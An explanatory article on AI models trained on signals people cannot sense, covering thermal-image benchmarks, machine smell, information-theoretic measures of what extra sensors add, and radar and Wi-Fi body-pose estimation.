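# What AI models gain from training on senses that people lack

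## What does it mean for a model to sense what people cannot?

The best-known AI models learn mostly from text, photographs, video and speech, which people made for other people to read, look at or hear. Some models also take in signals that no human sense picks up, such as the heat radiation of a warm body, radar echoes, satellite measurements in the infrared and the electrical activity of the brain. Instruments have long recorded such signals, but giving their readings to large trainable models, alone or together with text and photographs, is a newer practice. The hope is that the models will do things people cannot, or get better at tasks the models could already do.

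### From a camera to a list of numbers

A thermal camera, for example, measures the infrared radiation that every object gives off. Warmer surfaces give off more, so the camera can convert the radiation at each point of its picture into a temperature. The recording is a grid of temperatures with no colours. Software then adds false colours for the human operator, perhaps purple for cold and yellow for hot, and a colour bar that shows which temperature each colour represents.

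Thermal images are one *modality*. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a modality as "a way in which a natural phenomenon is perceived or expressed", and places modalities on a scale from raw (a sound recording) to abstract (the words extracted from it). For work with sensors, a more useful, narrower definition is a kind of input with its own physical source and format. Text is one example. Colour photographs, which engineers call RGB images because they record red, green and blue, are another. A modality is non-human if people cannot sense its physical signal without an instrument.

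The first part of a model, the *encoder*, turns a raw input, such as the grid of temperatures in a thermal image, into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can use, called the input's *embedding*. Training adjusts the encoder so that inputs that are alike in useful ways have embeddings that are close together. The embeddings of two thermal images of pedestrians should be near each other, and the embedding of an image of a parked car should be further away. A model that takes both photographs and thermal images can have a separate encoder for each and combine the results afterwards, or it can join the two inputs at the start and run them through one encoder. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Multi-modal Learning*, call the first arrangement late fusion and the second early fusion.

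To learn how thermal images relate to photographs, a model needs *paired data*, meaning the same scene recorded in both forms. Two public datasets contain such pairs. FLIR shows city roads, and LLVIP shows streets from a raised position. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses both in its test of how well multimodal language models, which accept images or other sensor readings as well as text, handle thermal images.

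### Where an advantage over people can come from

The thermal camera at night is the clearest case of exceeding human perception, because it supplies a physical signal that people cannot sense. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) lists other cases, such as wireless signals that reveal what is behind a wall. Much of the benefit in these cases comes from the instrument rather than the model, and a person who looks at the instrument's screen gets a good share of it.

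A model can also get more out of a signal that people already receive. In one ThermEval task, people and models estimate the temperature at a marked spot on a false-colour thermal image. People were off by 2.73°C on average, and Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal language model from Google, was off by 1.86°C. The camera had already turned heat into visible colour, so both only had to match a shade to a colour bar, which takes ordinary colour vision.

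Some signals combine too many measurements for a person to weigh together. In *Hypersensory Intelligence*, Claire Donoghue, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says scientists have mapped more than 4,000 volatile organic compounds (molecules that evaporate easily) in human breath, skin oil and other body fluids. A laboratory instrument can print the amount of each compound, and a chemist can read any line, but nobody can hold thousands of lines in mind and judge whether together they suggest an illness. Unlike in the thermal camera example, a better display would help very little. In an ARIA interview, *The missing sense in machine intelligence* (2026), Donoghue describes the aim as finding a complex pattern of markers, where older methods look for a single molecule.

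Smell also shows that there is no sharp line between what people can and cannot sense, since a rare person can smell what nearly everyone else misses. Donoghue recounts the case of Joy Milne, who has an inherited, unusually acute sense of smell and noticed a change in her husband's scent years before doctors diagnosed his Parkinson's disease. Chemists later confirmed the change by analysing skin oil.

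### A sensor in use and a modality in training

When a model has the signal matters as much as what the signal is. Suppose a car with a thermal camera drives along an unlit road. A pedestrian in dark clothes barely shows up in an ordinary photograph, but her body heat stands out in the thermal image, so the car's model gets information about this pedestrian that the photograph did not contain.

Consider a model that trained on thousands of paired photographs and thermal images but receives only photographs on the road. Training may have linked a certain faint smudge with a warm body, and the model may then outperform one that trained on photographs alone, but it receives no extra information about the road. If a scene with a pedestrian and a scene without one produce exactly the same photograph, the model has no basis for telling them apart, whatever it trained on. Similarly, a medical student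 who learned anatomy from scans is better at examining patients by hand, but those scans contain no information about the patient she is examining.

A sensor that is available when the model is used adds information about the case at hand, and information theory offers ways to measure how much. If a modality is available only in training, it changes how the model uses the information it already gets. Only experiments can show whether this change helps, and on how many tasks.

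### Better than whom?

Anyone who claims that a model exceeds human perception has to say what they compared it with. The easiest comparison for the model to win is with a person who has no instrument. A harder one is with a person looking at the instrument's display, such as a firefighter using a thermal camera. A third is with an older specialised algorithm, a formula or small program that engineers wrote for one job with the same sensor, often long before anyone tried a large model on it.

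Some results in ThermEval depend on what the models are compared with. Shrivastava and colleagues tested 25 models on the benchmark's roughly 55,000 questions about thermal images. In one task, the model compares the warmth of two people's foreheads, noses or chests. In another, it ranks one person's body parts from warm to cool.

| Task | Guessing | People with the thermal image | Gemini 3 Pro |
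|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two people (share correct) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Ranking one person's body parts (share correct) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Temperature at a marked spot (average error) | – | 2.73°C | 1.86°C |

In the comparison of two people, the model does better than an unaided person would, but worse than people using the display. The table has no score for people who saw only the bare scene, but guessing is a fair stand-in, because two foreheads a degree apart look the same to the eye. The model's score of 0.74 is well above chance. It would be accurate to report that an AI model had detected differences in body heat that people cannot see, and also that people with the same picture did better.

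When estimating the temperature at the marked spot, the model is more accurate than people reading the display but less accurate than the older algorithm, which looks up the temperature the camera stored for that pixel. The lookup has zero error by construction, because it also produced the task's correct answers. The comparison is not quite fair, since the lookup uses the stored temperatures and the model has only the coloured image. But a short program that matched the pixel's colour to the colour bar should be nearly as accurate as the lookup. A hospital or factory therefore has little reason to use a language model to measure temperature.

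A person without a thermal image can still estimate someone's temperature, because everyone knows roughly how warm a human body is. Shrivastava and colleagues found that two of the smaller models, MiniCPM and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL, sometimes ignored the thermal image and answered with a fixed value such as 37°C. Such an answer can be only a few degrees off without any sensing. Correctly comparing two people's temperatures is therefore better evidence that a model is using the thermal image than a low error in degrees, because general knowledge of bodies doesn't help with the comparison.

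### The optimistic claim

Several researchers and funders expect new modalities to provide much more than better measuring instruments. ARIA, which has funded the idea, wrote in *Emerging areas*, its 2025 list of new research areas, that "AI that transcends human sensory perception could unlock discoveries beyond our reach". Donoghue (2025) then stated the idea more fully in *Extending Our Perception*. She asks whether the goal of AI is "to mimic humans or extend our capabilities" and names the next paradigm "Hypersensory Intelligence". By this she means AI that engineers design together with its sensors, so that each shapes the other, as senses and brains evolved together in animals.

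Donoghue has three core beliefs. The first is that developers underuse most sensing modalities when they train models, and should turn to sensors that go "beyond human intuition" and produce very high-dimensional data. The second is that archived data from fixed sensors will bring the field only limited progress. The third is that people working with systems that use such high-dimensional data will gain a new kind of shared perception, which she calls symbiotic co-perception.

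She also observes, more specifically, that engineers often simplify data for human eyes before a model gets it. Her example is MRI. The scanner records measurements in a format called k-space, and a mathematical operation called the Fourier transform turns them into an image for the radiologist. The transform itself is reversible and loses no information, so the losses come from the steps around it. For instance, radiologists usually look at an image that shows the strength of the signal at each point but leaves out its phase.

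The document invites research proposals, and ARIA's own test for such a document is that it should be "important if true". The resulting programme, *Olfactory Perception*, is narrower than the document's title suggests. It has £65 million over four years to build a general-purpose artificial sense of smell. In *Olfactory Perception*, Donoghue (2026) announced the first call in August. It pays for work on a shared dataset of airborne chemicals, to which ARIA has assigned £27 million. Donoghue wants one system that handles at least three different applications and matches the sensitivity of the best existing benchmark. That benchmark could be a trained dog or a laboratory instrument, so beating the human nose would not be enough. She acknowledges that no clinically validated computer tool yet diagnoses disease by smell at the point of care, and that DARPA's Real Nose, an American military programme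 of the early 2000s, promised too much and left a lingering distrust of general-purpose systems.

ARIA has since moved Donoghue's research area into a wider one and says that its founding beliefs "still hold". In *Nature-Inspired Computation*, Donoghue and Bramhavar (2026) base their case for the wider area on AI's energy use and the limits of existing datasets.

*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many writers worry about advanced AI, shares this optimism. It compares language models trained only on text to the prisoners in Plato's story, who know the world only by shadows on a wall. It says people are in the cave too, because their evolved senses leave out echolocation, the detection of electric fields and infrared vision. Future AI could "think natively about radio waves and x-rays", and each new input would bring "new capabilities and insights",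 according to the essay. It describes itself as an intuition pump and contains no experiment. Its main support is the principle that it is easier to learn about a phenomenon by observing it directly than by inferring it from other data. That principle is plausible, and the essay accepts that new senses won't help with every task. A sense of smell would probably not improve a model's programming, though it might improve its cooking.

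*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* does not separate the two situations in the example of the car on the dark road: training on a sense and having that sense during use. A footnote defines an input as something a model experienced at some point in its training data. By that definition, the human senses that the essay lists as missing from current models (touch, temperature, pain and the sense of one's own posture among them) are gaps in training. But the closing example is a blind friend who plays ice hockey and would play better if she could echolocate the puck. She would have the echoes during the game, so her case supports putting sensors on machines. It is not direct evidence about whether training on echoes would make a model better at anything else.

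Liang, of the MIT Media Lab, is more careful about what is known. He observes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio, and sets out a decade of research to connect it with touch, smell, taste, signals from the body and physical sensors in homes and cities. He hopes for synergy, which he defines as "intelligent capabilities greater than the sum of their parts". He distinguishes this from cases in which a second modality repeats what the first already contained or simply adds a fact of its own. He also cites work that is hard to square with the cave comparison, in which language models appear to pick up some visual knowledge from text without receiving any images. *Position* (2025) uses stronger language. It argues for common standards in machine smell and calls the neglect of that sense a "foundational gap" on the way to "super-human intelligence".

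### Whose modalities?

All of these writers count modalities roughly as people count senses. Madaan and colleagues ask, "do human-defined modalities align with machine perception?" A person sees a colour photograph as one thing, but a model could treat its red, green and blue channels and its texture as four modalities. Text can go into a model as words, fragments of words or single characters, and characters work better for translation among many languages.

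The usual definitions of a modality do not settle what counts as a sense that people lack. *What is Multimodality?* (2021) notes that if the human senses define modalities, a printed sentence and a drawing belong to the same modality, because people see both. Yet researchers generally treat language and vision as separate modalities.

This question matters in practice for thermal images, because their false colours are added for people. One ThermEval task recoloured the same thermal pictures with different palettes, leaving the heat information unchanged, and asked models whether each was a thermal image or an ordinary photograph. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, scored 0.63 on LLVIP pictures before the change and 0.29 after it, which suggests that it had been relying on colour. Several newer models stayed at or near 1.00. But such a test still measures how well a model handles pictures made for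 human eyes, and Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that raw temperature grids are rare in public datasets.

Madaan and colleagues propose to settle the question separately for each task. Under their proposal, researchers would state what they take to be a modality, remove it, and see whether performance drops (an ablation). The results they collect from earlier studies vary widely. On NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of photographs, models do no better than guessing when they lose either the text or the images. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, removing one modality did not change the score.

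## When can an extra signal make a new task possible?

Someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of two cardboard boxes, puts an object in it and closes both. A model has to work out which box holds the object. It can only guess from a photograph of the closed boxes, but a radar whose waves pass through cardboard gives a reading, "left" or "right", that is correct 90% of the time. The radar makes the task possible, though the model will still sometimes be wrong. Information theory can measure the difference between the two signals and what a model gains from having both.

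### Counting what a sensor contributes

Before anyone looks, the two answers are equally likely. Information theory counts that much uncertainty as one bit. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which an observation reduces the uncertainty. If Y is the answer and A is the photograph, then

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty before the observation and H(Y|A) is what remains afterwards. The closed boxes look the same whichever of them is full, so the photograph provides 0 bits and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

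After a radar reading, the odds are 90 to 10. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the radar has provided about 0.53 bits. It provides only about half a bit, despite being right nine times in ten, because guessing is already right half the time and there is no way to tell which readings are wrong.

The number of bits also limits accuracy. By Fano's inequality, naming the right box 99% of the time requires at least 0.92 bits. One such radar reading provides less than that, so no software can reach 99% from it alone. An extra signal makes a new task possible when it raises the total number of bits above what the task requires.

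The *chain rule* gives the total for two signals, A and B:

I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A)

The last term is the information that B adds about the answer once you have A. A second sensor helps only by this amount. Anything it records about the colour of the cardboard, or repeats from the first sensor, adds nothing. The term is never negative, so an ideal user is never worse off with another sensor.

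| Signals available | Information about the answer | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the boxes | 0 bits | 50% |
| One radar | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| One radar and a copy of its reading | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Two radars with independent errors | 0.74 bits | 90% |
| Three radars with independent errors | 0.86 bits | 97% |
| Error-free radar that may be upside down | 0 bits | 50% |
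| The same radar and a photograph of its mounting | 1 bit | 100% |

A second radar with independent errors adds 0.21 bits of information, but the best accuracy stays at 90%. When the two radars agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. When they disagree, which happens in 18% of cases, neither is more likely to be right. The second radar therefore shows when to doubt the answer. This is very useful for a robot that can take another reading before it opens a box, but has no value for a model that must answer at once. A third radar settles these disagreements and raises the accuracy.

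For the last two rows, suppose the radar never errs, but a technician tossed another coin to decide whether to mount it upright or upside down, and upside down it swaps left and right. The reading alone is useless, and so is a photograph of the mounting, which contains nothing about the boxes. An engineer who tested each signal separately would discard both, even though together they give the correct answer. Logicians call this pattern an *exclusive or*.

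### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The term I(Y;B|A) mixes two kinds of help. A sensor may have evidence of its own, or it may have evidence that means something only beside the other sensor's. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, separated the two with a method called *partial information decomposition*. It splits the total into four parts, none of them negative: redundant information that both sensors provide (R), information unique to each sensor (U_A and U_B), and synergistic information available only from the combination (S). Then

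I(Y;A) = R + U_A

I(Y;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

and subtracting one line from the other leaves I(Y;B|A) = U_B + S. When a radar joins a photograph of the closed boxes, its 0.53 bits are all unique. A copy of its reading is all redundant, and the upside-down radar and the photograph of its mounting are purely synergistic. An older measure gave only the difference between synergy and redundancy. As Williams and Beer showed, a pair of sources with half a bit of each scored zero on it.

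The decomposition has four unknowns, but a researcher can calculate only three quantities (the information from A, from B and from both), so one of the unknowns needs its own definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each possible answer, then averaging over the answers. This compares how much information the sources provide but ignores whether it is the same information. Suppose one sensor shows which box holds a key, another shows which box holds a coin, and the task is to report both locations. If the objects were placed independently and each sensor provides one bit, the definition counts one bit as redundant, even though the sensors share no information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the definition does not fully capture redundancy and proposed a geometric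 one instead.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use a later definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. Synergy is the total information the sensors actually give about the answer, minus the smallest total they could give if each sensor still related to the answer as it really does but the sensors could relate to each other differently. For the key and the coin, this definition correctly gives one unique bit per sensor.

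Even so, the word "synergy" can mislead. Liang's research agenda uses it to mean a whole greater than the sum of its parts, but technical synergy doesn't require that. It includes the exclusive or, but also two noisy instruments used to check each other. For example, neither of the two ordinary radars with independent errors has any unique information, so both definitions count the 0.21 bits that the second radar adds as synergy. Yet the pair provides 0.74 bits, well below the 1.06 bits that their separate contributions add up to.

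Liang and colleagues estimated how much of each kind of information a range of real datasets contain. In VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, roughly 75% of the information was synergistic. This is plausible because its designers paired the same question with different pictures that had different answers. For predicting the survival of patients with pancreatic cancer, tissue images provided 0.06 bits of unique information, genetic measurements provided 0.08, and combining the two added 0.15. For lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, nearly all the useful information was in the genetic data.

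These estimates are better for ranking than for measuring. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, Liang and colleagues' two methods gave estimates of 0.14 and 0.15 bits. They also found that synergy was the hardest part for models to learn. Ten kinds of model captured an average of 0.21 bits of synergy, compared with 0.41 bits of redundancy. If that holds for physical sensors, models will tend to miss the information that only a combination of sensors can provide.

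The split also depends on how someone divides the inputs. Liang and colleagues described the same points once by horizontal and vertical position and once by angle and distance. The total information stayed the same, but the parts changed a lot, so the result depends on what counts as a modality, the problem raised earlier. Adding sensors also increases the number of parts, to more than 5 × 10²² with eight sources. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) calls the extension of information theory to three or more variables an open challenge. The usual figures are averages over a dataset, but *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the parts for a single case.

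### What training cannot add

Everything so far assumed that someone uses the signals perfectly. A real model has to learn how, and training might seem to offer a way around a missing sensor. The *data-processing inequality* rules this out. If software calculates Z from X and from nothing else that depends on Y, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

A model's answer is such a Z. If the photograph contains 0 bits about the full box, so does the answer, however large the network is. Training can't supply the missing information, because it sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, before anyone tosses the coin. The weights therefore can't depend on how the coin lands.

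Training can teach a model about boxes in general. If people favoured the left box instead of tossing a coin, a model could learn this and beat 50% without using the photograph. If a heavy object made the cardboard sag, the photograph itself would contain information, and whether the model finds that information may depend on training.

This second possibility explains why processing data can help even though it adds no information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing cannot improve an ideal two-class classifier, one that knows the exact probabilities. They then study a classifier that has to learn, which it does by averaging the training examples of each class and assigning a new example to the nearer average. Because the data form two bell-shaped clouds, this classifier becomes ideal with unlimited training examples.

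Turgeman and Tirer compress the data before classifying it, keeping the full distance between the two classes but discarding directions that contain only noise. According to an approximation that is accurate for data with many dimensions, this lowers the error for any finite number of training examples, provided they are split equally between the classes. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, cutting 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 reduced the error by about 5 to 6% of its original value. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, because the classifier learns to ignore the noise without the compression.

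Turgeman and Tirer saw the same pattern with noisy photographs. A standard image classifier was more accurate when another network removed the noise first. The denoising network had trained on 15,000 clean images that were not in the classifier's training set, so it added information about what clean pictures look like. A modality available only during training could help in a similar way.

Computing power is another reason why information may be present but out of reach. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. For a reader who can't decrypt it, it has practically none. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a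 permitted family of predictors, V:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here each H_V is the uncertainty that the best predictor in V leaves. If V includes every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Processing still can't help with the closed boxes, because Xu and colleagues also prove that an input statistically independent of the answer has zero usable information for every family.

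### Does learning from more modalities provably work better?

A new sensor can raise the limit on accuracy, but a model trained on finite data might still fail to benefit. In *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) set out to show when it does benefit. In their framework, an encoder turns all the inputs into an embedding, and a second component turns the embedding into an answer. They compare a model that trains and runs on a set of modalities with one that trains and runs on only some of them. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that trains with a sensor but runs without it.

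Huang and colleagues score an encoder by how far the best answers anyone could get from its embeddings fall short of the ideal. They write this shortfall as η, so a smaller η is better. Their first theorem says that, with high probability,

error(M) − error(N) ≤ η(M) − η(N) + a margin

where the margin usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of training examples, m, grows. With plenty of data, the comparison comes down to which model has the better encoder.

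The second theorem puts an upper limit on η for a single encoder. Adding a modality lowers one part of this limit, the error on the training data, because a larger model can ignore the new input and do as well as before. It raises another part, the model's complexity, which reflects how many different functions the model could represent and so how easily it could fit chance patterns in the data. Huang and colleagues conclude that an engineer should add a modality if the drop in training error outweighs the rise in complexity. The rise in complexity matters less as the amount of data grows.

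This is sensible advice, but it does not prove the claim in the title. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower value, so the second theorem does not prove that M's encoder is better. Huang and colleagues prove this only when both components are linear and the embedding has as many dimensions as the input, and they leave the general case open in a footnote.

The theorems assume that the measure of error is smooth and bounded, that the true encoder and the true answer function are among those training can choose, and that training finds the best possible fit to the data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption leaves out the difficulties of optimisation, and that extra modalities sometimes make real models worse. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) gives a theoretical explanation of one such failure. In its setting, joint training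 can learn fewer features from each modality than separate training would, so combining separately trained models works better.

Huang and colleagues trained models to classify the emotions in recordings of actors. Models using only text were right 49.9% of the time. Adding audio or video raised this to 51.1% or 53.0% (the paper's tables disagree on which figure belongs to which), and using all three raised it to 53.9%. With a thousandth of the training data, about 13 examples, models using all three were right only 32.2% of the time, less often than those using text and one other modality. That fits the warning about complexity, though scores from models trained on 13 examples are very noisy.

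In a simulation in the same paper, the benefit of extra modalities depended on how much they overlapped. The model had to predict a sum over four modalities, each a list of 100 random numbers. One list was enough for a perfect prediction when all four were identical. When they were independent, the squared error was about 302 with one modality, 207 with two, 103 with three and zero with all four. Each missing list left about 100 units of variation that the model could not predict, as expected from the theory.

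*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) gets closer to a general proof. It constructs a problem that a learner with two modalities can solve. Any family of models for a single modality is either too simple or too flexible, and keeps making a substantial error. The advantage requires the modalities to be connected but different in kind. In one example, about learning sine curves, each modality completely determines the other, so the second adds no information. Even so, a single training example is enough for a learner with both, while the problem is hard with only one modality.

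So a redundant signal can still greatly reduce how much data a model needs. According to the paper, this kind of advantage may disappear once data are plentiful. But the radar's advantage on the closed boxes would remain however many photographs were added, because none of them would show anything about the object inside.

### The price of seeing through the lid

The radar has this advantage because its waves are long. Cardboard fibres scatter and absorb visible light, whose waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. A 77 GHz radar, a type common in cars, uses waves of about 3.9 mm, and these pass through dry cardboard quite easily. (A metal box would stop them.)

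Longer waves produce a coarser picture. Waves spread out when they pass through an opening, which physicists call diffraction, and this limits the detail that any lens or antenna can separate. For a round opening, the smallest angle between two points that still appear separate is about

angle ≈ 1.22 × wavelength / aperture

where the aperture is the width of the opening and the angle is in radians. For a 77 GHz radar with a 10 cm aperture, this comes to 0.048. At a distance of 3 m, the radar blurs everything over about 14 cm. An eye with a 3 mm pupil, looking at green light, blurs over about 0.7 mm at the same distance, so its picture is some 200 times finer.

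A 14 cm blur doesn't prevent a model from finding which box is full if the boxes stand half a metre apart, but it makes it hard to tell a key from a coin. If the echo is strong, software can locate the centre of a single blur much more precisely than 14 cm, and radar measures distance separately, from the timing of the echo. But two small objects side by side, 5 cm apart, return nearly the same signal as one larger object. Training can help a model tell these cases apart only to the extent that noise doesn't hide the slight difference between the signals.

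Engineers can recover some detail by using a wider antenna, or by moving a small one along a track and combining its readings. A 1 m aperture would reduce the blur at 3 m to about 1.4 cm. No aperture would make this radar as sharp as the eye, because ordinary imaging cannot separate details much finer than half a wavelength, here about 2 mm. Imaging through walls often requires even longer waves. At the 12.5 cm wavelength of 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi, even a 1 m antenna has a blur of about 46 cm at 3 m, roughly the width of a person's shoulders. That may be enough to find someone behind a wall, but not to recognise a face.

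## How does a model learn from a signal that nobody can label by eye?

Most models learn from examples that people have labelled. For example, someone draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph, and the model trains until its own boxes match. This doesn't work for a radar that blurs a whole body into a few bright patches, because nobody can look at the patches and point to the left elbow. The labels have to come from another source, such as a camera that filmed the same moment, a blood test, or a diagnosis that a doctor makes years later.

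### A camera as teacher

In 2018, Zhao, Li and colleagues presented RF-Pose, a system that locates people's joints from radio reflections, in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*. They attached a web camera to the radio and recorded with both at once. An existing vision model, OpenPose, found the joints in each video frame, and these positions served as labels for the radio recording of the same instant. Once trained on these labels, RF-Pose needs only the radio. This method is called *cross-modal supervision* because a model trains on one modality with labels that software generates from another. Engineers call the model that supplies the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

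The radio transmits at a thousandth of the power of Wi-Fi, with waves about 5 cm long. It can tell apart reflections that differ by about 10 cm in distance, but only by about 15 degrees in direction, or nearly 80 cm at a distance of 3 m. Two rows of antennas map the reflections 30 times a second, one horizontally and the other vertically.

The snapshots are blurred and can also miss limbs, because the human body reflects like a mirror at this wavelength. A forearm at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the radio and doesn't appear in that snapshot. RF-Pose therefore takes in 100 snapshots at a time, a little over three seconds, during which most limbs turn towards the radio at some point. With only six snapshots, its score on the main accuracy measure fell from 62.4 to 30.8.

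Two encoders process the horizontal and vertical maps, and a decoder turns their combined output into 14 *confidence maps*, one for each joint or body point. Each pixel of a map holds a number between 0 and 1, the model's confidence that the joint is there. If the teacher's number for a pixel is T and the student's is S, the usual measure of their disagreement is

loss = −[T log S + (1 − T) log(1 − S)]

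added up over all pixels and maps. (The paper prints S and T the other way round, probably by mistake.) If the teacher gives a pixel 0.9, a student that also gives 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.33, and one that gives 0.2 incurs 1.47. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

Zhao and colleagues recorded more than 50 hours in 50 places around their campus, with hundreds of people walking, sitting, eating and using their phones. They trained on 70% of the recordings and tested in places that were not in the training data. For a second test, people moved about behind a wall, out of the camera's view. Eight extra cameras on the far side measured the actual positions of their joints, but the team did not use these recordings for training.

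The scores below are average precision, which rises when a system detects more of the people present and falls when it makes false detections. A predicted skeleton counts as correct only if it is close enough to the true one. The overall score is the average of the scores at ten closeness thresholds.

| System and scene | Overall | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Pose, people in view | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
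| OpenPose (the teacher), people in view | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| RF-Pose, people behind a wall | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |
| OpenPose, people behind a wall | fails | fails | fails |

RF-Pose kept most of its accuracy through a wall, falling from 62.4 to 58.1, although it was never trained on through-wall scenes. The wall's exact effect is uncertain because the two tests also had different scenes and slightly different numbers of people.

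Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a wall weakens radio waves but leaves the pattern of the reflections largely intact, so a person behind a wall produces much the same signal as a person in front of it, only fainter. It also helps that the network applies the same operations at every position in the maps, so what it learned about a body at one distance also works at another. When Zhao and colleagues traced which parts of the input influenced the output, they found that the areas around the people did and the strong reflection from the wall did not.

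This isn't guaranteed to work for every obstacle. RF-Pose fails behind a metal cabinet and struggles in crowds, because the cabinet and other people's bodies block the waves. Walls also vary more than the explanation suggests. *Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models on two wall conditions that were absent from their training. The best method correctly recognised people's activities 76.1% of the time in one condition and 63.6% in the other. In simulations, accuracy tended to fall as the walls became harsher.

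### Radio body sensing in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work has moved to equipment that could also serve as a communication network. *RadPose* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates three-dimensional poses with a 60 GHz device that sends data and senses reflections at the same time. The labels came from a vision model and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Over 21 scenes, the average error per joint was 16.2 cm in places from the training data and 18.8 cm in new ones. In a separate test, covering the antennas with cloth raised the error from 12.5 to 15.0 cm, and covering them with Styrofoam raised it to 13.4 cm.

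Cloth and Styrofoam are much easier to get through than a wall. Waves this short make a sharper picture than RF-Pose's, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they do not penetrate walls and furniture. RadPose also handles only one person at a time, and commercial Wi-Fi and 5G devices cannot yet run it because they don't transmit and receive simultaneously.

Models can already estimate a person's skeleton from ordinary Wi-Fi, though only roughly in rooms they weren't trained in. *RePos* (Hou and Ohtsuki, 2026) reports an average joint error of 8.7 cm on a dataset recorded in a single environment, and 25 to 30 cm on a different dataset when the test room was new to the model. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) had errors of 25 to 43 cm in new environments. Much of the error in *RePos* comes from putting the whole body in the wrong place. About 10 cm remained after Hou and Ohtsuki shifted, rotated and scaled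 each predicted skeleton to fit the true one.

Wi-Fi has been far more successful at the simpler task of identifying who is walking past. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology identified people with 99.5% accuracy from the status reports that devices send to a router, according to *Where There's WiFi, There's Surveillance*, a newsletter article. The privacy company Proton notes in *WiFi Can See You, No Camera Required* (2026) that the 197 people were known individuals, whose patterns the researchers could match to a database. The method does not identify strangers by name. Commercial products need even less detail. Linksys began selling motion detection over home Wi-Fi in 2019, and the security company ADT bought the firm behind that technology for $170 million in February 2026.

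Paired recordings are still scarce. Each new radar or setting needs its own synchronised camera sessions, and large public collections of human poses contain no radar data. *MIMORPHEUS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real pairs of poses and echoes to train a generator that produces a plausible radar echo from a pose, the reverse of the usual direction. The generator can then make several echoes for each recorded pose, or add echoes to poses from the public collections.

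Adding generated echoes to the training data reduced the average joint error of four radar models by 6.8 to 11.2%. The generated echoes contain no new radar measurements, because the generator learned about radar only from the original pairs. But they can help a model use those pairs better, much as the denoising network did for Turgeman and Tirer's image classifier. Poses from outside collections can also add information about how people move.

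### Matching two recordings without naming either

A camera can provide labels only for things that an existing vision model can detect. *Contrastive alignment* uses only the fact that two recordings belong together, so it needs no such model or list of things to detect. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) used it to link six modalities: images (including video), text, sound, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings.

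Take a batch of photographs, each with a thermal image of the same scene. One encoder turns the photographs into embeddings and another does the same for the thermal images, with every embedding scaled to length one. The similarity of two embeddings is then a number between −1 and 1. Training asks the encoders to make each photograph more similar to its own thermal image than to the others in the batch. For one photograph, the loss is

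loss = −log [exp(q·k₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)]

where q is the photograph's embedding, k₁ is the embedding of its own thermal image, and the sum runs over all the thermal images in the batch. The *temperature* τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar candidates. The fraction in the brackets is the share of the total that the correct partner gets, and the loss is zero only if that share is 100%.

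With three thermal images and a temperature of 0.2, the calculation could go like this:

| Thermal image | Similarity early in training | Share | Similarity later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own | 0.6 | 69% | 0.8 | 94% |
| A similar street | 0.4 | 25% | 0.1 | 3% |
| An empty car park | 0.1 | 6% | 0.1 | 3% |
| *Loss* | | *0.37* | | *0.06* |

An encoder that could not tell the three apart would give each a probability of one third and have a loss of 1.10. Early on, most of the remaining loss comes from the similar street, so training adjusts the encoder most to separate that pair. Girdhar and colleagues also apply the loss in the other direction, from each thermal image to the photographs.

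The temperature can matter a great deal. At 1.0, the early similarities in the table would give the correct partner a probability of only 41%. In ImageBind's trials with sound, raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 cut accuracy from 56.7% to 24.3%, while recognition from depth hardly changed.

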